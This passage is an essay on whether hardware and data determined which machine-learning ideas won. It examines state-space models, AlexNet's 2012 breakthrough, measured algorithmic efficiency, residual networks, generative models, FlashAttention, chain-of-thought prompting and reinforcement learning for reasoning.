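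Pure state-space models were therefore worse at one important ability, and faster chips alone would not fix that. The same seems true of linear attention, an approximation of attention whose compute also grows only in proportion to length. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) attributes linear attention's limited commercial use to difficulty picking out individual tokens, which matters for tasks such as completing code, although newer versions recover some of this ability. Still, neither family has been abandoned. Lahoti and colleagues note that NVIDIA, Tencent and others have built large hybrid models that match pure transformers and run much more efficiently.

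These models also have a speed problem. When Mamba generates text, it does only about 2.5 operations per byte of data moved from memory, while an H100 can do 295. *Characterizing the Behavior of Training Mamba-based State Space Models on GPUs* (2025) found that memory was the main bottleneck in training for every model it tested, and that faster matrix units would speed up only the matrix products. The design study *HEMERA* (2026) makes it possible to separate the effects of software and hardware. A Mamba-2 model with 2.8 billion weights used 15.6% of the computing capacity of an NVIDIA A100 with the original code and 46.1% with better kernels. On an accelerator design made for such models, it used 75.3% of the design's capacity. Better software therefore raised utilisation by a factor of about three, and different hardware raised it by a further factor of about 1.6. Higher utilisation doesn't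 necessarily mean higher speed, because a small chip can be fully used and still be slow.

Unstructured sparsity may be the clearest case of an idea losing on speed alone. Researchers can often delete a large share of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. But if the deleted weights are scattered irregularly, a chip that multiplies whole blocks of numbers gains little speed from the zeros. In 2020 Hooker described this kind of pruning as very successful but incompatible with the hardware of the time. She expected the next few generations of chips to fix this, because enough people already agreed that sparsity was useful.

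Diffusion language models are the hardest to judge. They start from a noisy or masked passage and refine many tokens at once over several passes. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) mentions them as an approach that might be better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware. It gives no measurements, and the arithmetic above gives some reason to doubt the hardware claim. A transformer that writes one token at a time for one user fetches all its weights for each token, while a diffusion model uses each fetch on many tokens and so should do more computation per byte. Poor fit with GPUs is therefore not the obvious explanation if diffusion models stay behind.

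### Is it luck to suit the hardware?

One objection is that one method can be called better than another only for a given machine. *The Hyperscale Lottery* (Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mamba-2's state updates, which can be computed one step at a time or in parallel blocks. The parallel method takes 56% more operations, but on an A100 it processes about 31 times as many tokens per second. Geens and colleagues calculate that the step-by-step method is slightly faster on a small chip for phones or robots.

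The same goes for whole designs. Mamba-3 does extra arithmetic for each byte of data it moves, which adds almost no time on a data-centre GPU that would otherwise wait for memory. On the small chip, this extra work increases the time to read a prompt by 22% for a model with 880 million weights and by 48% for one with 15 million. These figures were calculated for a hypothetical chip, not measured, but one would expect a slowdown.

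Defenders of the thesis can accept the objection and drop the word "superior", as *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) does. It argues that the lottery changed which ideas became cheap and convenient enough to dominate research, without proving that the alternatives were better. If the ranking of two ideas depends on the machine, and people built the machine for video games, then chance helped decide which idea won, even if neither is better in the abstract.

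The size of that part depends on whether the same ideas would have worked well on other machines. Geens and colleagues assume that moving one bit to or from memory outside the chip takes 15 picojoules and one operation takes 2. At those rates, moving a byte takes as much energy as 60 operations. If most chips that engineers could realistically build have a similar imbalance, then methods that reuse their data have an advantage that does not depend on the history of graphics cards. Matrix products would have done well on many kinds of machine. This argument is harder to make for details such as the block size that works best on a particular GPU.

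Critics also point out that engineers design hardware to suit algorithms. Google designed its TPU for neural networks and, according to Yazdanbakhsh, got 30 to 80 times more operations per watt from it on such work. Engineers have begun to do the same for the transformer's rivals. *Mamba-Family State-Space Model Kernels on a Programmable CGLA* (2026) lists several accelerators designed for Mamba, some reconfigurable and some with fixed circuits. But these run already trained models, and they appeared after Mamba had become popular on GPUs. Hooker replies that a chip pays for itself only if it stays in use for more than about three years, so designers optimise for ideas with proven customers, and a new idea has to do well on hardware built for its rivals first.

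The third objection comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In a 2019 essay, he argued that general methods that use growing compute eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. He called this the "bitter lesson" because researchers had repeatedly put their effort into the second kind. On this view, a method's fit with the hardware is a merit. As Google DeepMind researchers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg put the argument's conclusion on the blog Computer Architecture Today, deep learning "won fair and square". They add that a common platform has its own advantages, since every improvement to it helps everyone and ideas compete on more equal terms.

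Sutton's argument works well against the idea that neural networks beat symbolic AI by luck. Computing power was getting cheaper in any case, and a method that could turn more of it into better results had an advantage. The argument works less well for choices between methods that both improve with compute, because it was parallel matrix arithmetic in particular that became cheap. Recurrent networks can also use more operations, but until recently they had to perform them one after another, and chips' sequential speed was improving much more slowly.

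Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also have some doubts about the lesson. They note that Moore's law made hardware about 30,000 times faster between the 1980s and 2020, and that a single algorithm, which uses a tree structure to find a data point's nearest neighbours, sped up that task by a similar factor. A field that looks only for methods made of matrix products could miss an improvement of that size. They also describe a vicious circle in which nobody uses alternative hardware because it lacks support, and it lacks support because nobody uses it.

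### What would refute the thesis?

Parts of Hooker's essay are almost impossible to refute. She appeals to the "Anna Karenina principle", that a project fails if any one of many necessary factors is missing. In hindsight, one can nearly always find a missing factor, and it will often be a chip or a piece of software. Charles Babbage's mechanical computer of 1837, another of her examples, failed partly because he had difficulty making parts precisely enough. But the historical record would look much the same for an idea that would have failed even with perfect parts.

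A weaker version of the thesis, that the ranking of ideas depends on the machine, is easy to test. It would be false if methods kept the same order on CPUs, GPUs, TPUs and phone chips at equal cost. The capsule and Mamba results suggest that the order changes.

The strong version of the thesis says that better ideas have lost because of their tools. To test it, researchers could list methods that the field dropped for being slow, choosing them before anyone knows how they will perform. They would then write good kernels for each method, or simulate a chip that suits it, and compare it with the winner at equal energy use and equal tuning effort. Hooker would be right if a good number of the dropped methods won, but if nearly all still lost, the field had been choosing well and the strong version would be wrong. *ParaRNN* comes close to such a test for one method, with roughly a draw as the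 result. One case cannot settle the question, especially since the researchers chose the method themselves and altered it.

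## What made the 2012 breakthrough possible?

In autumn 2012, AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet competition with an error rate about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. Several rival systems had all but one or two of AlexNet's ingredients, which makes the case useful for comparing ideas with physical inputs.

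### From zip codes to graphics cards

AlexNet is a convolutional network, a design that dates from 1979. Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives only a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share the same weights, since an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. AlexNet's first layer, with 96 shared filters of 11 × 11 pixels, therefore needs only about 35,000 weights, whereas connecting every value in a 224 × 224 colour image to 4,096 neurons would take 617 million. Yann LeCun's team trained a convolutional network with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes how most vision researchers kept using hand-designed features for another two decades.

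Meanwhile, a few groups tried training neural networks on GPUs. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) lists the early attempts. Oh and Jung reported a 20-fold speed-up over a CPU in 2004, but Chellapilla and colleagues got only a fourfold speed-up with convolutional networks in 2006. In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, its system for general-purpose programming on GPUs. Raina and colleagues used GPUs in 2009 to train another kind of deep network orders of magnitude faster than before. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory achieved a 50-fold speed-up with ordinary networks in 2010 and a 60-fold speed-up with deep convolutional ones in 2011. These figures depend on how good the CPU program was, so they don't form a precise trend, but by 2010 GPU training clearly worked.

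### The celebrated idea of 2006

Deep networks seemed too difficult to train from random weights, so many researchers at the time thought an idea was missing. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in Toronto appeared to have found it in unsupervised pre-training, and the term "deep learning" dates from about then. On MNIST, a standard test with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, their pre-trained network got 1.2% of the test digits wrong.

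Four years later, Cireşan's team cut the error to 0.35% with plain backpropagation and no pre-training. Schmidhuber writes that, given this result, making better use of modern hardware seemed more important than developing better algorithms. But most of the improvement over 1.2% came from training on deformed copies of the digits, a technique already two decades old. With only slightly shifted copies, the error was 0.95%. Without a GPU, though, it would have taken far too long to train a large network on so many deformed copies.

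AlexNet's developers also left out pre-training, the field's most celebrated idea, to keep their experiments simple. They still expected it to help, but the network achieved its breakthrough result without it.

### AlexNet and its two scores

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with eight layers and 60 million weights. The first five layers are convolutional. The other three contain most of the weights and are fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. The training set had 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Training took about 90 passes through the set, which lasted five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for video games. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so each held half of it.

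Three techniques made training faster or reduced overfitting, which is when a network does much better on its training images than on new ones.

- ReLUs sped up learning. In a test on a small network, they reached a given training error six times faster than the older tanh function.
- Data augmentation supplied altered copies of the photographs. The program cut random patches of 224 × 224 pixels out of images of 256 × 256 and mirrored some of them, which gives 2,048 variants of each photograph. It also varied the colours.
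- Dropout switched off a random half of the neurons in two of the fully connected layers each time the network processed an image. A neuron could then not rely on particular other neurons, and had to learn something useful by itself.

The competition's main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among a system's five best guesses. People quote AlexNet's as either 15% or 16% because the team submitted two entries. ImageNet's official results list 16.4% for the entry that averaged the predictions of five networks and used only the supplied training images. The other entry, which added two networks first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images, scored 15.3%. The runner-up, a team mostly from the University of Tokyo, combined several classifiers based on hand-designed features and scored 26.2%. It is fairer to compare this with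 16.4%, since that entry used no extra data. A single AlexNet scored 18.2%, so averaging explains only a small part of the lead.

### AlexNet on older computers

*AI and compute* (2018), an analysis by OpenAI, estimates AlexNet's training compute in two ways. A forward pass takes about 1.5 billion FLOP per image, and adding the backward pass triples that. For 1.2 million images and 90 passes through the dataset, the total is a little under 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The second method multiplies the hardware's speed by its running time. Two GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, would perform 5 × 10^17 FLOP in 5.5 days at an assumed 33% of that peak.

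The same job would probably have taken between six months and two years on a CPU in 2012. If a GPU was 60 times faster, as Cireşan's team found, then 11 GPU-days become 660 CPU-days, or 1.8 years. A well-tuned CPU program would have been faster. A four-core desktop chip of the time had a theoretical peak of about 200 billion FLOP per second, and at 17% of peak, the rate that *AI and compute* assumes for CPUs, the job would have taken about 170 days.

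If workstation speed doubled every two years, it rose by a factor of 128 between 1998 and 2012. Training on a 1998 workstation would therefore have taken roughly 60 to 230 years. Even if this estimate is ten times too high, nobody would have started the run.

Training could also be spread across many machines. According to Epoch AI, two language models from 2007 used 7.7 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, both more than AlexNet, on 400 and 1,500 processors respectively. In 2012 another team trained a network with a billion weights on 1,000 ordinary machines without GPUs. A large organisation could therefore have paid for AlexNet's final training run at least five years earlier, if it had known what to train.

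Cheap GPUs mattered at least as much for the experiments that led to AlexNet as for the final training run. Hsu recounts that Alex Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. At 5.5 days each, about 65 full runs fit into a year, compared with two at best on a CPU.

New ideas also reduced the compute needed for training. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks if they had used older types of neuron instead of ReLUs. If the sixfold speed-up from ReLUs applied to AlexNet in full, each run would have taken about a month without them. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would take roughly five years to provide the same speed-up.

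### AlexNet on older datasets

The labelled image datasets of 2005 contained at most tens of thousands of images, and AlexNet would almost certainly have overfitted them badly. At about 10 bits per label, ImageNet's 1.2 million labels contain 12 million bits, or one bit for every five of AlexNet's weights. A set of 50,000 images in 100 categories has about 330,000 bits, or one for every 180 weights. This comparison is crude, because networks can learn well with more weights than it suggests. But even on ImageNet, AlexNet overfitted substantially until the team added dropout and altered copies of the training images.

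A smaller network of the same kind would have done much better. CIFAR-10, a 2009 dataset similar in size to the older ones, has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories. The best published error without training on altered copies of the images had been 18.5%. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) reported 15.6% with a convolutional network and dropout, and the AlexNet paper mentions a four-layer network that reached 11%, though perhaps under different conditions. So convolutional networks could beat their rivals on small datasets, at least with the methods of 2012, but they needed ImageNet to learn a thousand categories from full-sized photographs.

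Features learned from ImageNet were also useful for other datasets. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a close variant of AlexNet on ImageNet, kept its layers fixed and retrained only the final classifier on two older datasets, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. The resulting network convincingly beat the best previous results on both. These datasets were probably too small to train the whole network, though they were good enough to test it.

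ImageNet alone was not enough, since every team in the competition had the same photographs. The 2010 winner had a top-5 error of 28.2%. In the two years before AlexNet, work on hand-designed features lowered the best published error on the same test images by only 2.5 points, to 25.7%.

### Dropout on the same photographs and cards

The Toronto team had another convolutional network running on ImageNet before AlexNet was finished. Hinton and colleagues described it in July 2012, in the paper that introduced dropout. They trained it on a single GTX 580 with and without dropout, so the method changed while the images and the type of chip stayed the same. The table gives top-1 error, the share of the 2010 competition's test images for which a system's first guess was wrong.

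| System | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2010 competition | 47.1% |
| Best older method | 45.7% |
| Toronto network without dropout, one GPU | 48.6% |
| Toronto network with dropout, one GPU | 42.4% |
| AlexNet, two GPUs | 37.5% |

The deep network set a record with dropout, but without it did worse than the hand-designed features, even though it still had ImageNet, a modern GPU, ReLUs and augmentation. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of dropout, because the version without it also lacked two large fully connected layers and trained for half as long. But Hinton and colleagues had left those layers out because they made the results worse without dropout.

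If dropout also lowered AlexNet's error by six points, AlexNet without it would have had an error of about 44%, about two points lower than the best older method. That would still have been a record, but by an ordinary margin. The second GPU contributed less. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the full network's top-1 error was 1.7 points lower than that of a network trained on one GPU with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers.

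### Why DanNet changed less

DanNet, the convolutional network from Cireşan's team, is the closest thing to a control experiment. It was the same kind of network and also ran on NVIDIA's GPUs, but its developers did not enter the ImageNet competition. It won four other contests, which involved Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, microscope images of brain tissue and signs of cancer in tissue samples. Hsu dates all four wins to 2011, but Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution*, dates them from May 2011 to September 2012, with only two in 2011.

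The traffic sign contest suggests that DanNet's lead was large enough to impress people. DanNet got 0.56% of the signs wrong, against 1.16% for human test subjects. The nearest rival, another neural network, made three times as many errors as DanNet, and the best non-neural method made six times as many. DanNet's lead over older methods was proportionally much larger than AlexNet's.

The more likely explanation is that vision researchers did not regard these contests as tests of their own problem. Traffic signs are flat, standardised symbols, the images measured only 48 × 48 pixels, and neural networks had been reading digits since 1989. Many researchers also thought that a vision system had to be carefully designed by hand. In the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference rejected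 a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gives no insight into how to design a vision system. ImageNet was harder to dismiss because it consisted of ordinary photographs, the entrants included well-known vision groups from Oxford, Amsterdam and the French institute INRIA, and, according to ImageNet's own analysis, AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all the categories.

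ImageNet does not explain the whole contrast between DanNet and AlexNet, because the networks also differed in other ways. DanNet used neither ReLUs nor dropout. Epoch AI lists a network that the same team published in 2011 at 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP, about a twentieth of AlexNet's compute. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) brought DanNet to the leading vision conference only in the summer of 2012, a few months before AlexNet won, so the field had little time to react. Even AlexNet did not convince the veterans who heard Krizhevsky present it that October.

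### How much depended on Krizhevsky?

Krizhevsky was unusually good at writing fast code for GPUs. He had written *cuda-convnet*, a fast GPU program for convolutional networks, before Ilya Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet. He then extended it to run on several cards. Hinton later said of Krizhevsky's part, "Alex made it work". Without him, this team would probably not have won in 2012.

Krizhevsky's skill probably brought the breakthrough forward by a year or two, but other people could do similar work. Cireşan's team had its own fast program by early 2011, and it may have missed winning on ImageNet mainly because it was working on other problems. Krizhevsky also published his code, so others could repeat the result without his skill. Within about a year, Zeiler and Fergus had used code based on his to train their variant in 12 days on a single GTX 580. They looked at which patterns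 each filter responded to and noticed that the first layer missed a good deal of detail. They made that layer's filters smaller and more closely spaced, and the new version beat the original.

### What arrived last

People who were involved disagree about what mattered most. In the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues call Fei-Fei Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Schmidhuber argues that the only really important task at the time was to speed up known techniques with GPUs, and that ReLUs and dropout helped but were not needed to win vision contests. They were not needed in the contests that DanNet won, but on ImageNet the Toronto network lost to older methods until it had dropout. Zeiler and Fergus credit large datasets, fast GPU programs and better ways to prevent overfitting. Their explanation fits the measurements best.

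The last ingredient to appear was an idea, dropout, in July 2012, after ImageNet was completed in 2009 and the GTX 580 came out in late 2010. Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation had existed for about twenty years before there were enough photographs and cheap computing, and dropout followed less than three years later. Data and hardware explain why the breakthrough came in the 2010s and not the 1990s, and the late ideas help to explain why it came in 2012 and not 2010.

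Schmidhuber traces even the late ideas back decades, ReLUs to a 1969 paper and dropout to a similar method from 1990. If he is right, both were available all that time, but few people had a use for them. Dropout is most valuable in networks large enough to overfit badly, and researchers could not train very large networks until they had fast GPUs. The Toronto team also chose its designs by testing many of them on held-out images, which takes a lot of compute, so cheap GPUs made it easier to discover which ideas worked.

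If somebody had perfected dropout in 1998, it would have improved smaller networks, as a later rerun of LeCun's 1989 network with modern methods also suggests. But training AlexNet would still have taken decades on the hardware of the time, and the photographs it was trained on did not exist. If nobody had thought of dropout by 2012, the photographs and GPUs would still have been available. Several groups were already training deep networks on GPUs, and one of them would probably have found another remedy for overfitting within a few years.

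## Which advances needed no new hardware or data?

Dropout improved the Toronto network on photographs and graphics cards that the team already had. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, tested how far such ideas could have taken researchers with much older equipment. He tried them on the network that Yann LeCun's team had trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes.

### A 1989 network with the methods of 2022

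The 1989 network had fewer than 10,000 weights and learned from 7,291 small images of digits. Karpathy's copy got 82 of 2,007 test digits wrong. He then changed the training method but kept the same images and network size. A loss function for choosing among categories let the network fit its training images perfectly, but test errors rose to 87. A newer optimiser, the rule that uses derivatives to adjust the weights, lowered them to 72. Training on copies of the images shifted by up to one pixel lowered them to 43, and dropout combined with ReLUs lowered them to 32. Karpathy also trained the old and new versions on 50,000 images, about seven times as many.

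| Test errors out of 2,007 | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Methods of 2022 | 32 | 24 |

The better methods alone removed 50 errors, leaving 32. The extra images alone removed 28, and both together removed 58, leaving 24. Ideas and data could therefore partly replace each other here, probably because a shifted copy of a digit provides some of the same benefit as a new one. The difference between 32 and 24 errors is small enough to be partly chance.

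The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used shrunken digits from MNIST. His copy of the network did somewhat better than the original, which made 102 errors. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe the improvement as needing no additional compute, but training took almost four times as long. On the 1989 workstation, that would have been almost twelve days instead of three.

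Hindsight is a bigger problem, because Karpathy already knew which methods were worth trying and could repeat the original training run in 90 seconds on his laptop. A researcher in 1989 would have had to think of dropout and then wait more than a week to see whether it helped. The experiment shows that better ideas would have worked on the old equipment, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found them using that equipment.

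Some later ideas didn't help. A miniature vision transformer, with about as many weights and FLOP as the 1989 network, did worse than the convolutional design. Karpathy also notes that residual connections and normalisation layers, both standard today, become useful mainly in much larger networks. He concludes that if he were sent back to 1989, he would eventually need a bigger computer to make further progress.

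### The falling cost of AlexNet's accuracy

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained newer networks on the same ImageNet photographs as AlexNet until each matched the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet. The compute required fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same period. EfficientNet, which needed the least compute, took 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass.

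The factor of 44 is not very precise. Hernandez and Brown calculate that it would have been 30 if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes instead of 90, which would have lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. But they think 44 is more likely to underestimate progress. The comparison starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever compute AlexNet saved over older methods, which might have needed an enormous amount to match its accuracy.

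The calculation also covers only the final training run. EfficientNet came partly from architecture search, in which a program automatically tries out many designs. The compute for that search isn't included, so the result measures only how much compute a good idea saves once it has been found.

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than a hundred vision networks, treating each year of progress in methods as equivalent to multiplying compute by some factor. They estimate that better methods halved the compute needed every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. In their model, the halving time falls from almost eight months for a top-1 accuracy of 60% to less than one month for 88%, because old methods might never reach the higher accuracy with any amount of compute.

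Epoch AI's summary of the study attributes roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to better methods and 10% to data. These percentages don't contradict the argument that credit for a joint result can't be divided, because they come from a convention called the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could be added. Suppose a better method alone raises accuracy by 10 points, more compute alone also raises it by 10, and both together raise it by 40. Whichever is added first gets credit for 10 points and the other gets 30, so each averages 20. The resulting 50–50 split doesn't show that half of the gain required both.

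Erdil and Besiroglu also found that the share of improvement due to better methods fell over time. They attribute 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 network, to better methods, but only 25% of the improvement from a slightly later network to BiT-L, which was much larger and trained on more images.

### Thirty-six ideas behind two language models

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute it takes to find new ideas. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open language models of 2024. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

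Nine of the 36 advances needed a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these are ways to divide the same calculation among many chips. Since the mathematical result is the same, researchers only had to show that the program ran faster, which takes a few training steps, not a whole training run. Researchers still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. According to Barnett's table, they tested five of the nine on the equivalent of 16 to 480 H100s.

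Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train the language model GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more than eight H100s. The hardware estimate is weaker than the one for total compute because the table gives hardware figures for only 23 innovations, 13 of which needed no more than eight H100s. Of the 13 innovations without hardware figures, 12 used more compute than GPT-2's training run, so many of them probably used more than eight H100s.

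The compute used per innovation has also grown, by a factor of about 2.5 a year when innovations with negligible FLOP are excluded. The computing speed that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. Barnett calculates that if this trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP. Researchers with more chips may simply run bigger experiments, so the trend doesn't prove that ideas are becoming harder to find with little compute.

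Barnett counted only the published experiments behind successful ideas, so his figures exclude failed ideas and preliminary tests. Most of the papers also did not include the later work needed to confirm that an idea still helps in a large model. The conclusion is fairly robust to these omissions, though. If every innovation took ten times the published compute, 15 of the 36 would still fit within GPT-2's training compute, compared with 21 at the published figures. On the other hand, the researchers behind these innovations had plenty of compute and little reason to limit its use, so they might have managed with less.

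### Shortcuts for deeper networks

By 2015 researchers knew that deeper networks tended to recognise images better, but that results got worse beyond a certain depth. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained networks with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet and found that the deeper one had the higher error, even on its own training images. This was odd because the deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and using the extra ones to pass the numbers on unchanged. Training for three times as long didn't help.

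Their solution was to add each block's input to its output. A block that used to compute F(x) now computes F(x) + x, so training only has to push F towards zero for the block to leave x unchanged. These shortcuts add no weights and almost no arithmetic. They cut the 34-layer network's top-1 error from 28.5% to 25.0%, using the same photographs and compute. A 152-layer version needed less arithmetic per image than a well-known 19-layer network from the previous year, and a group of such networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

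Textbooks of the 1990s already described networks with a shortcut, a direct connection from input to output. But when Kaiming He and colleagues added shortcuts to an 18-layer network, the error fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Shortcuts became important only when researchers could train networks of 30 layers or more, which required fast GPUs and two other recent ideas, better starting weights and normalisation layers. Another group published a similar design, "highway networks", in the same year as He's paper, which suggests that researchers found the solution soon after they ran into the problem.

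### Two ways to generate pictures

Generative adversarial networks needed even less new hardware or data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trained two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator to fool it. If an image is three times as common among real images as among generated ones, the best possible discriminator gives it a probability of 3/4. When the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, that probability is 1/2 for every image.

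"Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) needed no new data, because its experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an existing set of face images. The hardware was probably sufficient long before 2014. Training two networks with a million weights in total for 50 passes over MNIST's 60,000 digits would take about 2 × 10^13 FLOP, assuming six operations per weight per example. The total is perhaps 5 × 10^13 because the generator's training signal also has to pass through the discriminator. A 1998 workstation could have done this in a few days, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for AlexNet.

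The idea did build on recent progress with classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues write that the field's greatest successes had come from backpropagation, dropout and units such as ReLUs, and that earlier generative models had trouble using such units. Their design could use all three. They did not claim to produce better images than existing methods, so the early appeal was the approach rather than record results.

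Diffusion models took longer to succeed. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) borrowed the idea from the physics of systems such as ink spreading in water. They added noise to images in many small steps until only noise was left, and trained a network to reverse each step. The network can then turn pure noise into a new image. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* reports that the results looked worse than those of adversarial networks and took much too long to generate. Sohl-Dickstein did not think people found the work exciting at the time.

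Five years later, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, generated excellent images after training on CIFAR-10, one of the datasets used in 2015. The main changes were in the network and the training objective. A noisy image can be written as √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where x is the original image, ε is random noise and a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over the steps. The network was trained to predict ε, with the squared error of its prediction as the loss. With the same network and data, replacing the more complicated objective that the theory prescribes with this one improved the FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, from 13.5 to 3.2.

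Faster chips made this work easier but were probably not essential. Training took 10.6 hours on a small group of TPUs. If they ran at a third of their peak speed of 420 trillion FLOP per second, training used about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly eleven times AlexNet's compute. The best consumer graphics card of 2015 could have done this in about a month at the same utilisation, so a laboratory with several cards could have run some experiments.

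Diffusion models had mostly been missing ideas from other areas. Ho and colleagues used a version of residual networks from 2016, a normalisation method from 2018, and attention and position codes from work on transformers. They also drew on a related method that Yang Song, then a student at Stanford, had published in 2019 without knowing about diffusion models. According to Quanta Magazine, Ho was convinced he needed great-looking images to get other researchers' attention. The approach had already worked on 50,000 tiny images before the large image generators that followed used far more data and compute.

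### FlashAttention, an old technique for a newer bottleneck

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a faster way to compute exactly the same attention as before. The standard program writes the whole table of scores, one for each pair of tokens, to the GPU's large but slow main memory, then reads it back for the next step. FlashAttention divides the table into blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip. Attention turns scores into weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in its row, but a block holds only part of a row. The program therefore keeps a running sum and the largest score so far, and rescales the earlier results whenever it finds a larger score. For the backward pass, it recalculates the blocks instead of storing them.

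On the same A100 GPU, FlashAttention used more arithmetic than standard attention, 75.2 billion floating-point operations instead of 66.6 billion. But it reduced traffic to and from slow memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Both of its techniques, working in blocks and recalculating intermediate results, were already well established.

FlashAttention would have been of little use in 2012. By the time it appeared, chips' arithmetic had sped up much more than their memory, and transformers had made attention over long texts a major use of computing time. FlashAttention also made it harder for rival designs to compete with the transformer. Many researchers had proposed approximations that reduce the arithmetic in attention, but Dao and colleagues write that many of these weren't faster in practice. For texts of up to 512 tokens, exact attention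 with FlashAttention was faster than every approximation they tested, although some approximations became faster beyond about a thousand tokens.

### Reasoning in steps

Chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described in 2022, needed no training. They put a few worked examples with intermediate steps into a language model's prompt, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. This raised the share of school mathematics problems that PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, solved in one test set from about 18% to about 57%. One likely reason is that a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results.

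Anyone could have typed a chain-of-thought prompt years earlier, but it would not have worked without a very large model. Wei and colleagues found clear gains only in models with around 100 billion weights or more, while smaller models tended to produce fluent but illogical steps. PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, was trained on 780 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

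The same is true, on a larger scale, of reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 but published few details of the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and described the training in a paper. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from the pre-trained model DeepSeek-V3 without using human examples of reasoning. The training program had the model attempt each problem several times, checked the final answers automatically, and adjusted the weights to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The model's success rate on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

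The basic algorithm dates from 1992, when Ronald Williams published a method for adjusting a network's weights according to the rewards that follow its random choices. The method needs some successes to learn from, because if every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards equal the average and the weights don't change. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 15% of the time gets at least one right with probability 1 − 0.85^16, or about 93%. A model that succeeds one time in a million would need about 60,000 groups of 16 attempts, on average, to succeed once. An untrained network would do far worse. If it chose at random among 100,000 tokens, its probability of producing a particular 20-token solution would be 10^−100.

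Pre-training lets a model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work. It also supplies useful habits, such as checking a result or trying another approach, because people's writing contains many examples of them. Reinforcement learning can then make these habits more frequent. Researchers still disagree about how much it creates new abilities and how much it only makes existing ones more reliable.

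DeepSeek's experience supports this explanation. Its researchers first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. V3 was newer as well as larger, so size alone may not explain why the method worked better on it. Other groups later succeeded with small models, often ones pre-trained heavily on mathematics. This suggests that the starting model has to be good at the task but not necessarily very large.

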